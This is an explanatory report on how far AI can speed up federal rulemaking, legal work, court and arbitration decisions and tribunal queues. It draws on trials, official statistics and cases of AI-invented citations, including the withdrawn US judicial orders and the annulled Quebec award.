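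Even the plan's supporters allowed almost all of the 30 days for work other than generating the text. The department had demonstrated the tool to more than 100 employees in December. The presenter entered a few keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

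The presenter also claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. If the rest took staff as long as usual, the writing would go five to ten times faster. But checking an unfamiliar draft also takes time, and the department had fewer people to do it. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

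After a draft exists, a significant rule still has to go through most of the process:

1. Experts and lawyers check the draft.
2. The White House's regulatory office reviews it, generally for up to 90 days.
3. The department publishes the proposal and takes comments, for a recommended 60 days or more.
4. Staff read the comments, answer the relevant ones and revise the rule.
5. The White House office reviews the final version, again for up to 90 days.
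6. The department publishes the rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

The periods in steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 add up to 270 days, about nine months, if the White House office uses all its time. The office can be faster, but the total doesn't include the time needed for checking and for answering comments.

CEQ's rules give an idea of how long the process takes in practice. The Federal Register notice on the withdrawal lists the dates of all three recent revisions.

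| Revision of CEQ's NEPA regulations | Proposal published | Final rule published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 January 2020 | 16 July 2020 | 6 months |
| 2022 | 7 October 2021 | 20 April 2022 | 6.5 months |
| 2024 | 31 July 2023 | 1 May 2024 | 9 months |

AI could save more time before the proposal is published. The 2020 revision took 35 months, 29 of them between the executive order that started the work and the published proposal. If those 29 months had been cut to the Transportation Department's 30 days, the revision would have taken about seven months. That is the most AI could have saved, because CEQ spent part of the 29 months asking the public for early comments and deciding what it wanted the rules to do, and a drafting tool can't make those choices unless officials let it.

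Comments don't always take long to sort, either. CEQ received about 108,385 submissions on the withdrawal of its regulations. About 90,000 were form letters from organised campaigns, and only about 457 were unique. A simple program could group the form letters in minutes, but the final rule came out more than nine months after the comment period closed.

The delay made no practical difference because CEQ had used an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency answers comments. That rule removed CEQ's regulations months before the final version came out, and none of the comments changed the agency's conclusion. Using an interim final rule saved far more time than reading the comments faster would have. The method works best for removing rules, and an agency must have a legal reason to use it.

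The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, had a more ambitious plan. A presentation that leaked to the Washington Post in July 2025 proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, partly by having AI draft the legal documents for lawyers to edit. The target date was January 2026, but the great majority of federal regulations were still in force after that date.

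Language models can plausibly do well at finding rules to repeal, since they can compare thousands of rules with the laws that authorize them. But the Administrative Procedure Act treats the repeal of a rule as rulemaking, so unless an exception applies, a repeal has to go through notice and comment as a new rule does. Even if an AI took only a day to list 100,000 rules for repeal, officials would still have a very large number of proceedings to complete.

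The Transportation Department's plan had produced little by the time ProPublica described it. One employee said the department had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished. Zerzan seemed to care more about the number of rules than their quality. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. That approach could backfire, since courts can block rules that an agency fails to explain. It would also send many more drafts to the same White House office. Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to use AI this way at other agencies.

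### Other countries' ways to cut delay

Some governments treat an authority's silence as approval, which is a stronger penalty for missing a deadline than any in BAAJA. Under the European Union's revised Renewable Energy Directive of 2023, an authority has one month to answer a complete application for a solar installation of up to 100 kilowatts. If it doesn't answer, the applicant has the permit, as long as the system doesn't exceed the capacity of the existing grid connection.

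Argentina adopted a broader version in 2024, in the economic reform package known as the Ley Bases. When the law leaves officials no discretion over an authorisation and they miss the deadline, their silence counts as approval. Matters such as public health and the environment are exempt. Limiting the rule to decisions without discretion is sensible, because those are the decisions that software can check.

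Unlike America's instant solar permits, silent approval can let through an application that no person or program has checked. AI would therefore help authorities in these countries mainly by finding the applications they need to refuse before the deadline. An overloaded office could use it to screen every application in the first few days and pass the doubtful ones to staff.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI a formal role in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to help write and revise laws with AI, and the government forecast that lawmaking would become up to 70% faster. Such a gain is more plausible there than in Washington because fewer steps follow the draft. The Federal National Council can advise on a bill but cannot block it.

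### New brakes on data centres and energy projects

Some of the new law slows things down. BAAJA requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states, to change its pricing so that data centres pay their share of the existing grid and any additional costs they cause. The aim is to keep those costs off household bills. Developers may have to wait for the new pricing before they know what a connection will cost, which could delay some investments.

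The law speeds up reviews for renewable energy as well as fossil fuels, but wind and solar developers worry that the administration will keep blocking their projects. CBS News reports that some Democrats expect it to do so while favouring oil and gas. Deadlines give these developers limited protection because an agency can refuse a permit and still meet the deadline. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and may try to change the law, though they would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

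In 2026 Texas also paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause delays every applicant, even one whose AI can complete the application in minutes.

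## Does AI make legal work and court decisions faster?

Congress reduced the delay from lawsuits over federal permits by limiting who can sue and what a court can do if the challengers win. AI might also reduce it by making the lawsuits themselves faster. It could do the same for ordinary disputes over debts, leases and contracts, which can also take years to reach a judgment.

### From first advice to judgment

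A dispute that runs its full course has six steps. AI can help with all of them, but rules limit who may offer that help. The table describes the situation in the United States.

| Step | What AI can do now | Who may use it | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explain the law and suggest defences | Anyone can ask a chatbot, but a company or charity that gives tailored advice through one risks a lawsuit | Finding out what happened |
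| Drafting | Write letters, complaints and contracts | Lawyers, and people acting for themselves | Checking the facts and citations |
| Filing | Fill in forms and assemble exhibits | The same people, though some courts ban AI | Waiting for the other side's answer |
| Disclosure of evidence | Sort documents by relevance and confidentiality | Lawyers on both sides | Arguing over what each side must hand over |
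| Hearing | Transcribe what people say | Lawyers, courts and arbitrators | Finding a date, and hearing witnesses |
| Decision | Check a file against legal requirements and draft the reasons | Judges and arbitrators, as long as a person decides | The judge's other cases |

The best evidence that AI speeds up legal work is for drafting. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks and had others work without it. Students with AI were consistently much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly.

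*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial of two tools from 2024, Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step. Both tools improved quality, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. If all of that gain were speed, a two-hour job would take between 52 and 80 minutes. The true time saving was probably smaller, because the work also got better. The working-paper version gives separate productivity ranges of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview.

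Errors offset some of the time saved. AI World (2026) reports that Vincent AI invented sources about as often as students without AI, but o1-preview introduced additional ones. The same summary cites a separate test in which Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, invented or misstated material 17% of the time. In another test, experienced public defenders asked Google's NotebookLM 100 questions after it was given a small set of relevant briefs. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports problems with 66% of the answers, including failure to address legal nuance.

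*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by a co-author of the Vincent AI trial, acknowledges that a skilled lawyer may find it quicker to write a document than to fix an AI draft, but suggests that the evidence is turning in AI's favour. In a field study described in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), 90% of legal aid staff who had the tools for a month said they were more productive. Like the PermitAI testers' 50% figure, this is their own impression, and nobody timed their work.

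Even much faster drafting may save a small law firm little time. In a 2017 survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms, lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day. They spent the rest on finding clients, administration and collecting payment. If AI halved the time spent on billable work, it would free about 14% of the day. A tool that handled invoices and appointments might free more.

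Some people who file without a lawyer now submit material that an AI made up. Mondaq's *Specter Aviation Limited v. Laprade* describes a Quebec dispute over an aircraft in which the court sanctioned Laprade, who represented himself, after he cited false authorities several times. Canada's Federal Court has dismissed proceedings because of invented references. Each false citation also takes up the time of the opposing lawyer and the judge, who have to search for a case that doesn't exist.

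### The argument that AI won't help by itself

These gains are all in tasks, and clients care about the result. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that even very capable AI will not, by default, get people the legal results they want at lower cost. Kapoor and Narayanan are the computer scientists who list regulation among the "speed limits" on AI, and Justin Curl was then a law student at Harvard. Their argument runs as follows:

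1. AI can help people with legal problems only if the rules on who may practise law let them have it, and those rules are strict and unclear.
2. Where two sides compete, each needs to do better than the other. If AI makes both more productive, both do more work and neither gains.
3. Even if legal work became almost free, judges, lawyers and clients would still need time to read, understand and decide.
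4. So legal work will become cheaper, but legal results won't, unless institutions change.

The argument is about cost. Its parts differ in how much they matter for elapsed time, because a lawyer can save twenty hours on a case without getting a judgment any sooner.

### Who may give legal advice

American states forbid people without a law licence to apply the law to someone else's case, and in some states doing so is a felony. Most states also restrict who can own a law firm or share its fees, which keeps out investors who might build cheaper services.

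The charity Upsolve ran into the first rule in New York, where people sued over a debt can answer by ticking boxes on a form. One box is for "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. The court agreed, but an appeals court struck down the order because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. An AI that explained the form would face the same uncertainty. According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), New York legislators were considering a bill to make chatbot operators liable for output that amounts to unlicensed legal practice.

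LegalZoom, which prepares routine documents online, has faced lawsuits of this kind since at least 2011. It paid customers in Missouri, changed its business model and accepted conditions in North Carolina. The rules slowed the company, but it still sells its services.

Two states have tried loosening the rules. Arizona dropped its limits on law firm ownership, and the number of authorised businesses grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah let businesses apply for waivers, then tightened its requirements, and the number fell from 39 to 11 over the same period. Utah's regulator had received only 20 complaints in total. That gives little support to the fear of widespread harm, though it doesn't prove the services were good, because clients often can't judge the quality of legal advice.

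Licensing rules do restrict organisations that want to offer AI advice, but they restrict individuals much less, since people can already describe their eviction notice to a chatbot. The rules also don't stop lawyers from using AI in their own work. They affect who gets help more than how long a case takes, and relaxing them could even lengthen some cases. More than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose because they never respond. A defendant who gets advice and files an answer turns a quick default judgment into a contested case, which may well be fairer but takes longer.

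### When both sides work faster

Curl and colleagues' main precedent for competition cancelling out productivity gains is the move from paper to digital documents. In American litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a step called discovery. Search software made each document cheaper to check, but companies also kept far more documents. Each side also had a reason to make work for the other, because the side with higher costs tends to accept a worse settlement. A party could request too many documents, or respond to a request by burying the useful papers under thousands of irrelevant ones.

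Discovery still accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. Average litigation costs per Fortune 200 company rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees. An association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

The precedent is suggestive but not strong, because Curl and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little evidence to say what digitisation caused. The rise from $66 million to $115 million covers all litigation costs, so it could partly reflect more lawsuits or higher fees. The figures also end in 2008, well before lawyers had today's AI, and they come from companies and defence lawyers, who have an interest in showing that discovery costs too much. At most, the history shows that extra work can cancel out savings.

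American judges can limit discovery because federal rules require requests to be "proportional" to the needs of the case. But if AI makes each document nearly free to check, a judge may find a much larger search proportional.

The argument that faster drafting by one side prompts more drafting by the other is weakest where nobody is competing. A will has no opposing side, and Curl and colleagues accept that their objection doesn't apply to estate planning. A standard lease is similar, since most landlords and tenants don't haggle over the wording and so have no reason to answer a quick draft with more drafting. AI does save time on these documents, but often only a little, because templates and online forms had already made them quick to produce.

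Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, even as lawyers' software improved. The legal scholar John Coates thinks the extra pages deal with real new risks, which would mean clients benefited from them. Others point out that German contracts seem to work about as well with fewer words. If they are right, much of the length comes from the threat of American litigation, and AI could easily make contracts even longer.

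Legal disputes also vary in how evenly matched the two sides are. When two large companies use the same AI tools, the tools may give neither an advantage. When a tenant has no lawyer and the landlord has a good one, an AI that gives both the same help narrows the gap.

The contest between the two sides lengthens a case only if the extra work adds days to the steps that hold up the case. Ten times as many pages will delay a case if people write and read them all, but might add only an afternoon if each side's AI did both. So the second premise, applied to delay, depends on the third, because extra pages slow a case down only when a person has to read them.

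### How fast people can read and decide

Curl and colleagues expect judges who receive large numbers of AI-written filings to take longer or delegate more to assistants. Some overwhelmed American courts already delegate debt cases to assistants or run "judgeless courtrooms" with loose rules of evidence. Contracts have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a company that receives fifty well-drafted clauses in a second still needs someone to work out what they mean for the business.

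This premise is partly about values. They call their view that people ought to stay involved in legal decisions a normative position. Someone who would let an AI settle a parking fine dispute has no reason to insist on human involvement in that case. The legal duties that keep a person in charge are a separate obstacle.

In a trial by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, AI that highlighted the important passages in legal complaints cut reading time by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries of the same complaints saved no time and didn't improve the work. Readers may have gone back to the original to check the summary, while highlights took them straight to the right sentences.

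AI may also help people understand a case better. In the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz describes a trial in which law students who used AI early in a legal analysis did better later, even after they lost access to it. The trial also found risks in using AI to revise. If the result holds for judges, they could read cases faster and still know them well.

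### Could the rules of procedure change?

The strongest reply to Curl and colleagues is Abramowicz's argument in *Law's Cost Disease* that much of American procedure depends, often implicitly, on the high cost of legal work. Class actions, arbitration and summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial, all save money. On some readings, two Supreme Court decisions that made it easier to dismiss lawsuits early do too. If AI made legal work much cheaper, the reasons for these shortcuts would weaken, and judges could let more cases go ahead.

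Some rules would adjust without reform, because judges already weigh costs when they decide how much discovery to allow or how much process someone is due. Others would adjust slowly, if at all. Judges rarely admit that cost shaped a doctrine, so Abramowicz wants them to say so now, which would make the doctrine easier to change later.

Abramowicz gives reasons to doubt that today's bottlenecks are permanent, but he doesn't show that cases would get faster. He expects cheaper legal work to bring trials back, because fewer people would need to settle to save money. He also thinks lawmakers could replace some fixed rules with flexible standards, such as "reasonable", which produce more nuanced decisions and give people more to argue about. A case that would have settled in a month could end in a trial a year later. People may prefer a better hearing to a quicker one, as they have with merger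 contracts and medical tests. He thinks AI will probably make legal work much more productive, but perhaps not within the next decade.

In *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, Bibas (2025), a federal appeals judge, says he thinks lawyers have protected their own business at the expense of people who can't pay $200 an hour. He would license trained non-lawyers to handle simple matters, as medicine does with nurse practitioners, and let people use AI. He sees little need for special bans on AI because judges can already punish careless filings, including those with unchecked citations.

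His best evidence on delay, which doesn't involve AI, comes from one California county's small-claims court. Cases there took an average of 57 days from complaint to trial, while a federal case usually takes years. The court handled about 5,000 cases a year in a single courtroom, or about 20 each working day. The comparison favors the small-claims court because its disputes are smaller and simpler. Still, its speed comes from informal rules that assume nobody has a lawyer, and a federal court that kept its present rules would be unlikely to match it, even with excellent AI.

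Bibas also suggests that judges or clerks ask the questions themselves in simple cases, as judges in Social Security disability hearings already do. This would avoid the contest between the parties, because neither would control how much evidence the other had to read. For complex cases, Curl and colleagues recommend something similar, with special masters to manage discovery and neutral experts chosen by the judge. Bibas is more hopeful about AI than they are, but he also wants the procedure to change.

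### AI that helps courts decide

The clearest measurement of AI in a court's own work comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt asks for a default judgment, and court staff check the request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Staff receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, though the files average about 55 pages.

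Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, checked 188 cases in which the court had already granted judgment. In 4%, defects should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. The team then worked with the court's judges and lawyers to build a "Default Assistant", which assesses each requirement and highlights the evidence in the original file. A person makes the decision.

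In a controlled trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. They were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate with it on the average requirement. The gains were largest where the reviewer had to search the whole file, with up to 62% fewer errors and 34% less time. But the students had more time than the court's staff do, and the people who built the assistant also ran the trial.

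At four minutes each, the court's 30,000 reviews take 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time job. The AI assistant would save roughly 520 of those hours. The team's research assistants, who applied the requirements carefully, needed 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, reviewing every request would take about 7,050 hours, or about 5,200 if the AI assistant saved the same share of time, which is still more than two and a half times what the court spends now. If Los Angeles uses the tool to stop wrongful judgments, its staff will therefore spend more hours on these cases than they do today. Judges there are already considering stricter rules of evidence that would take more time to apply.

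Some courts have too many nearly identical claims, and German courts have used software to sort them. The higher regional court in Stuttgart worked with IBM to develop OLGA, an assistant that picks out the key facts in appeals over manipulated diesel emissions so that judges can group similar cases and reuse passages from earlier rulings. Frankfurt's local court tested a comparable tool, Frauke, on passengers' claims for delayed flights. The judge still decides each case. As with Louisiana's method for broadband projects, the tools help most when thousands of files differ in only a few facts.

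Evidence on judges' other decisions is thinner. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* cites a study of Brazil's Supreme Court that found AI shortened the time needed to reach judgments, and Curl and colleagues mention an early report that AI is helping Brazilian courts resolve cases faster. In criminal courts, AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, according to the review *Man and Machine* (2026). Judges who get a prediction still seem to make up their own minds, so the predictions probably save them little time.

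### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, so they can also agree to involve AI. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the best-known example. The AI arbitrator covers two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses, and both sides must opt in. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past awards, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The AI summarises each side's case and lets the parties correct the summary. A human arbitrator then reviews the summary and the AI's draft award, and can change or rewrite the award before issuing it.

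The American Arbitration Association has given two figures for the time its AI Arbitrator could save. Its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, advertises 20% to 25%, based on early testing. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the association said cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%. Neither figure describes completed cases. As of March 2026 the AI Arbitrator had not issued an award, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reports that many lawyers like the idea but don't want to go first.

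The procedure makes the larger claim hard to meet. According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the respondent has ten business days to answer, and the two sides then exchange three submissions at ten-day intervals. If everyone uses the full time, about 44 days pass before the AI has summarised anything or the parties have accepted a human arbitrator. Cases could finish in 30 days only if the parties filed early. The association sets the timetable, so it could shorten the waits, and lawyers using AI might not need ten days to reply.

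### When AI errors undo a decision

A decision-maker's mistakes cause more delay than a lawyer's, because someone has to reverse the decision and start again. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained invented quotations and other errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

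Correcting an error made with AI can take months, as a Quebec case shows. On 8 August 2025, the arbitrator Michel Jeanniot ended a dispute between an adult care provider and a health authority, ruling that the claim had come too late. The care provider and its association went to court in November. According to the Quebec Superior Court (2026), they argued that the award relied on legal sources that did not exist, which suggested that AI had written it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that AI had invented every legal citation in the award. The court set the award aside on 22 April 2026, according to Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026). The judge accepted that arbitrators may use AI for help, but not to make the decision. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal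 Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

The parties lost 257 days between the award and the judgment that cancelled it, and then had to begin again. If an AI arbitrator saves 30 days per case, as the American association's more hopeful figures imply, one such failure cancels the time saved in eight or nine successful cases. A tool that people check properly should do much better. In the United States, such an award might stand. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that courts there can rarely examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that an invented citation alone would overturn an award. The losing party in an American case could therefore get a final decision sooner than the care provider in Quebec did, but be unable to overturn it even though it rests on invented cases.

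## Does cheaper filing make the queues longer?

Courts and agencies are adopting AI to handle cases faster, but AI also makes cases cheaper to file. In an early 2026 lecture, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, said the cost and scarcity of lawyers used to limit the number of claims, whereas AI "can create them for free". He expected many more claims. Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, quote the lecture but reply that it isn't yet clear where, or how far, AI is responsible for rising caseloads.

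### How a rise in filings can double the wait

The simplest formula in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time a case spends in an office from arrival to decision:

average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ (mu) is the number of cases the office can handle in a month, and λ (lambda) is the number that arrive. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that the office handles them one at a time, that some take much longer than others, and that λ is smaller than μ. The average time depends only on the office's spare capacity, μ − λ.

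Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a month and receives 90. The average case takes three days, 90% of which is waiting. Then the office buys an AI tool that raises its capacity to 120 cases a month.

| | Cases it can handle per month | Cases that arrive | Spare capacity | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.1 month (3 days) |
| AI in the office only | 120 | 90 | 30 | 0.03 month (1 day) |
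| AI in the office, filings up 28% | 120 | 115 | 5 | 0.2 month (6 days) |
| AI in the office, filings up 33% | 120 | 120 | 0 | No limit |

If filings stay the same, the tool cuts the time to a third. If applicants also use AI and file 28% more cases, the time is double what it was before the tool, even though the office handles each case faster. At 110 filings, a rise of 22%, the time is unchanged. At 120, the office has no spare capacity and the queue keeps growing.

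Real cases take months or years, partly because they also wait for replies and fixed periods, so the example illustrates how waits respond to volume but doesn't predict their length. Cheaper filing can also reduce μ. If AI makes each file longer or harder to check, the office handles fewer files in the same time, and the wait grows even if the number of cases doesn't.

### People without lawyers in American federal courts

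Two large studies measure how filings in American federal courts have changed. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass lawsuits. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved a pro se litigant, someone who goes to court without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490, while lawyers filed about as many cases as before. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants.

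The cases also became busier. Courts log every motion, response, order and hearing as a docket entry, and Shah and Levy matched 46 million entries to the cases. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than they did before AI. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of cases, but each case also had 38% more entries. Cases with lawyers had 23% more entries each.

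Even so, pro se cases filed between 2023 and 2025 took the same amount of time to end as those filed between 2015 and 2019. Judges dismissed about 63% of the newer cases that ended within 180 days, compared with 60% of the older ones.

The unchanged duration is some evidence against a simple reading of the queue formula. By Shah and Levy's count, total civil filings in 2025 were 14.4% above their earlier average. In the example, a rise of that size without extra capacity would take the office from 90 cases to 103, past its limit. The federal courts must have had more spare capacity than that office, or they now spend less time on each case. The strain may also appear later. Shah and Levy found much the same pattern when they followed cases for a full year. But their data ends in December 2025, so that check leaves out nearly every case filed that year, when activity rose most.

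In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson examined about 2.8 million filings from the 2008 to 2025 fiscal years. The share from plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.94% afterward. The average total number of filings per quarter rose by only 2.9%, because represented filings fell slightly. This is much less than Shah and Levy's 14.4%, mainly because it averages the whole period since ChatGPT's release, while their figure covers only the latest year.

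According to Cohen-Sasson's figures, the courts received few extra cases, but the mix of cases changed. The new mix still matters for the queue because judges must read pro se complaints generously and often have to explain procedure to the people who file them.

Cohen-Sasson also tested whether AI-assisted complaints do better, using 12,842 pro se complaints in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. The test scored each text on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, certain favourite words and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints that people wrote freely, without a court form, the flagged ones cited more law but did no better:

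| Complaints since ChatGPT, written without a court form | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where a judgment favoured one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

Too few plaintiffs won for the small difference in wins to mean anything. The other rows suggest that AI helps people write something that looks like a legal complaint without giving them a better case. Some of these people may have had weak cases that they would not otherwise have filed. An early dismissal takes less of a judge's time than a trial, but someone still has to read the complaint.

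### Is AI the cause?

The timing points to AI, since the pro se share had been flat for almost two decades. A local cause is unlikely, because pro se filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual figure before ChatGPT in all but six states. The growth was concentrated in cases where most of the work is writing a clear account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit, while patent and securities fraud cases grew little. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

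None of this proves that AI caused the rise, and neither study claims it does. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no group without access to compare against. Some other change after 2022, such as cuts to legal aid, could have led more people to represent themselves. The detector's sample also contains too few pro se complaints, so lawyers probably wrote many of the flagged documents.

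Cohen-Sasson found that pro se filings per quarter rose by 54.7% after ChatGPT's release, so about 35% of filings since then are above the old level. The share of freely written complaints flagged by the style test is about 14 percentage points higher than it was for older ones. If none of the people who filed those extra flagged complaints would have sued without AI, the complaints could explain roughly two fifths of the rise. AI's full effect could be larger, because the test misses people who only asked a chatbot whether they had a case or who heavily edited its draft. It could also be smaller, because some of the people whose complaints were flagged would have sued anyway.

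### Britain's tribunals

British tribunals, which handle disputes over matters such as jobs, benefits and immigration, have much longer queues. The government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) gives these figures for April to June 2026:

| Tribunal | Cases received | Cases closed | Open at the end of June | Filings, change in a year | Open cases, change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
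| Employment (single claims) | 14,000 | 6,100 | 70,000 | +28% | +51% |
| Social security and child support | 46,000 | 31,000 | 129,000 | +55% | +63% |
| Immigration and asylum | 22,000 | 17,000 | 156,000 | −21% | +48% |
| Gender recognition | 430 | 590 | 1,100 | −41% | −32% |

In the first three, more cases arrive than leave, so the queue formula has no solution. The employment tribunals would need almost three years to close the claims already open, even if nobody filed another.

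Judges blame AI for part of this. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* reports that tribunals across Great Britain used to get about 20 requests a year for interim relief, an emergency order to keep paying a dismissed worker, and that each regional office now gets about 20 a month. One health service employee used the chatbot Grok to draft a 282-page claim with 67 allegations, then told the judge that he meant to rely on about a tenth of them but couldn't say which. Judge Barry Clarke, who heads the tribunals in England and Wales, sees no sign of the economic downturn that usually brings more claims.

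Other causes contribute. The same article reports that employment lawyers point to the Employment Rights Act 2025, and that judges think it is prompting people to come forward. The act can't explain the whole rise of roughly 60% since 2022/23, because much of that came before it. Staffing is another cause. Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis*, a law firm's account of research on the subject, describes a shortage of judges and administrators. In EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), judges describe the evidence that AI makes claims more complex as anecdotal. The official statistics can't settle the matter, because the government has suspended its data on how many claimants have a lawyer.

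The older shortage would have increased the employment tribunals' backlog even without the past year's rise in filings, whatever caused that rise. A year earlier the tribunals received about 10,900 single claims a quarter. If filings had stayed at that level, the backlog would still have grown by about 4,800 in the latest quarter, about three fifths of the actual 7,900.

Tomlinson (2024), in *Why Has There Been a 264% Increase in Asylum Appeals?*, found that government policy was the main reason appeals to the immigration tribunal rose from 8,019 to 29,172 in one year. The Home Office, the interior ministry, had been clearing a backlog of old asylum claims, and many people it refused then appealed. An agency that uses AI to decide cases faster could also cause a rise in appeals. Filings at the tribunal have since fallen, but appeals now take an average of 65 weeks, 13 weeks longer than a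 year ago.

Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026), in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, studied the tribunals that mostly hear disputes between individuals and the state. In a summary published by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, they attribute the growth in backlogs since 2021–22 mainly to demand, because tribunals still close about as many cases per sitting day. A modest increase in sitting days, about 13% in social security and 35% in immigration, could have absorbed that demand. The small gender recognition panel absorbed a spike in applications in 2025 by more than doubling the number it closed, and its queue shrank.

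### Australia's Fair Work Commission

The strongest claim about AI comes from Justice Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which settles workplace disputes. The commission used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. It received about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, and Hatcher forecast 50,000 to 55,000 for 2025–26. In a speech quoted by Tomlinson and Meers, he said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the principal cause.

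Much of his evidence is the wording of the applications, which he says is easy to recognise. Mondaq's *Rise Of AI “Slop” Fair Work Claims* reports that he also tested ChatGPT himself, telling it that he had been dismissed and giving it a few facts that did not support a reasonable case. In less than ten minutes it produced an application ready to file, a witness statement with a largely invented story, and an estimate that he might realistically get $15,000 to $40,000.

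The experiment shows how easily AI can produce a weak claim, but not how many people have filed one. The timing also fits his account poorly, because filings jumped by about a third in 2023–24, when AI text was still rare in American complaints (1% in Shah and Levy's sample for 2023 and 3.5% for 2024). Australian workers may have taken up AI sooner, but something else probably contributed to that first jump. Mondaq's *New Legislation To Address AI And The Fair Work Commission's Caseload Challenge* also mentions paid agents, who bring claims on workers' behalf for a fee. AI is a more convincing explanation for the growth since 2025.

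The commission must also cut its budget by about 11%, even though its workload has grown by 75% in three years, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). If it makes the cut, it will have about half as much money per case as it had three years ago, so the larger workload and the smaller budget would both contribute to any delay there in 2027.

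### Judicial review and complaints to public bodies

People also use AI to challenge government decisions, including through judicial review. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, count 3,647 applications to the Administrative Court in England and Wales in 2025 and 2,630 in the first half of 2026. If the second half matches the first, the year's total will be 5,260, up 44%. The judge in charge of the court told a meeting in June that he suspects the cause is people who have no lawyer and are using AI.

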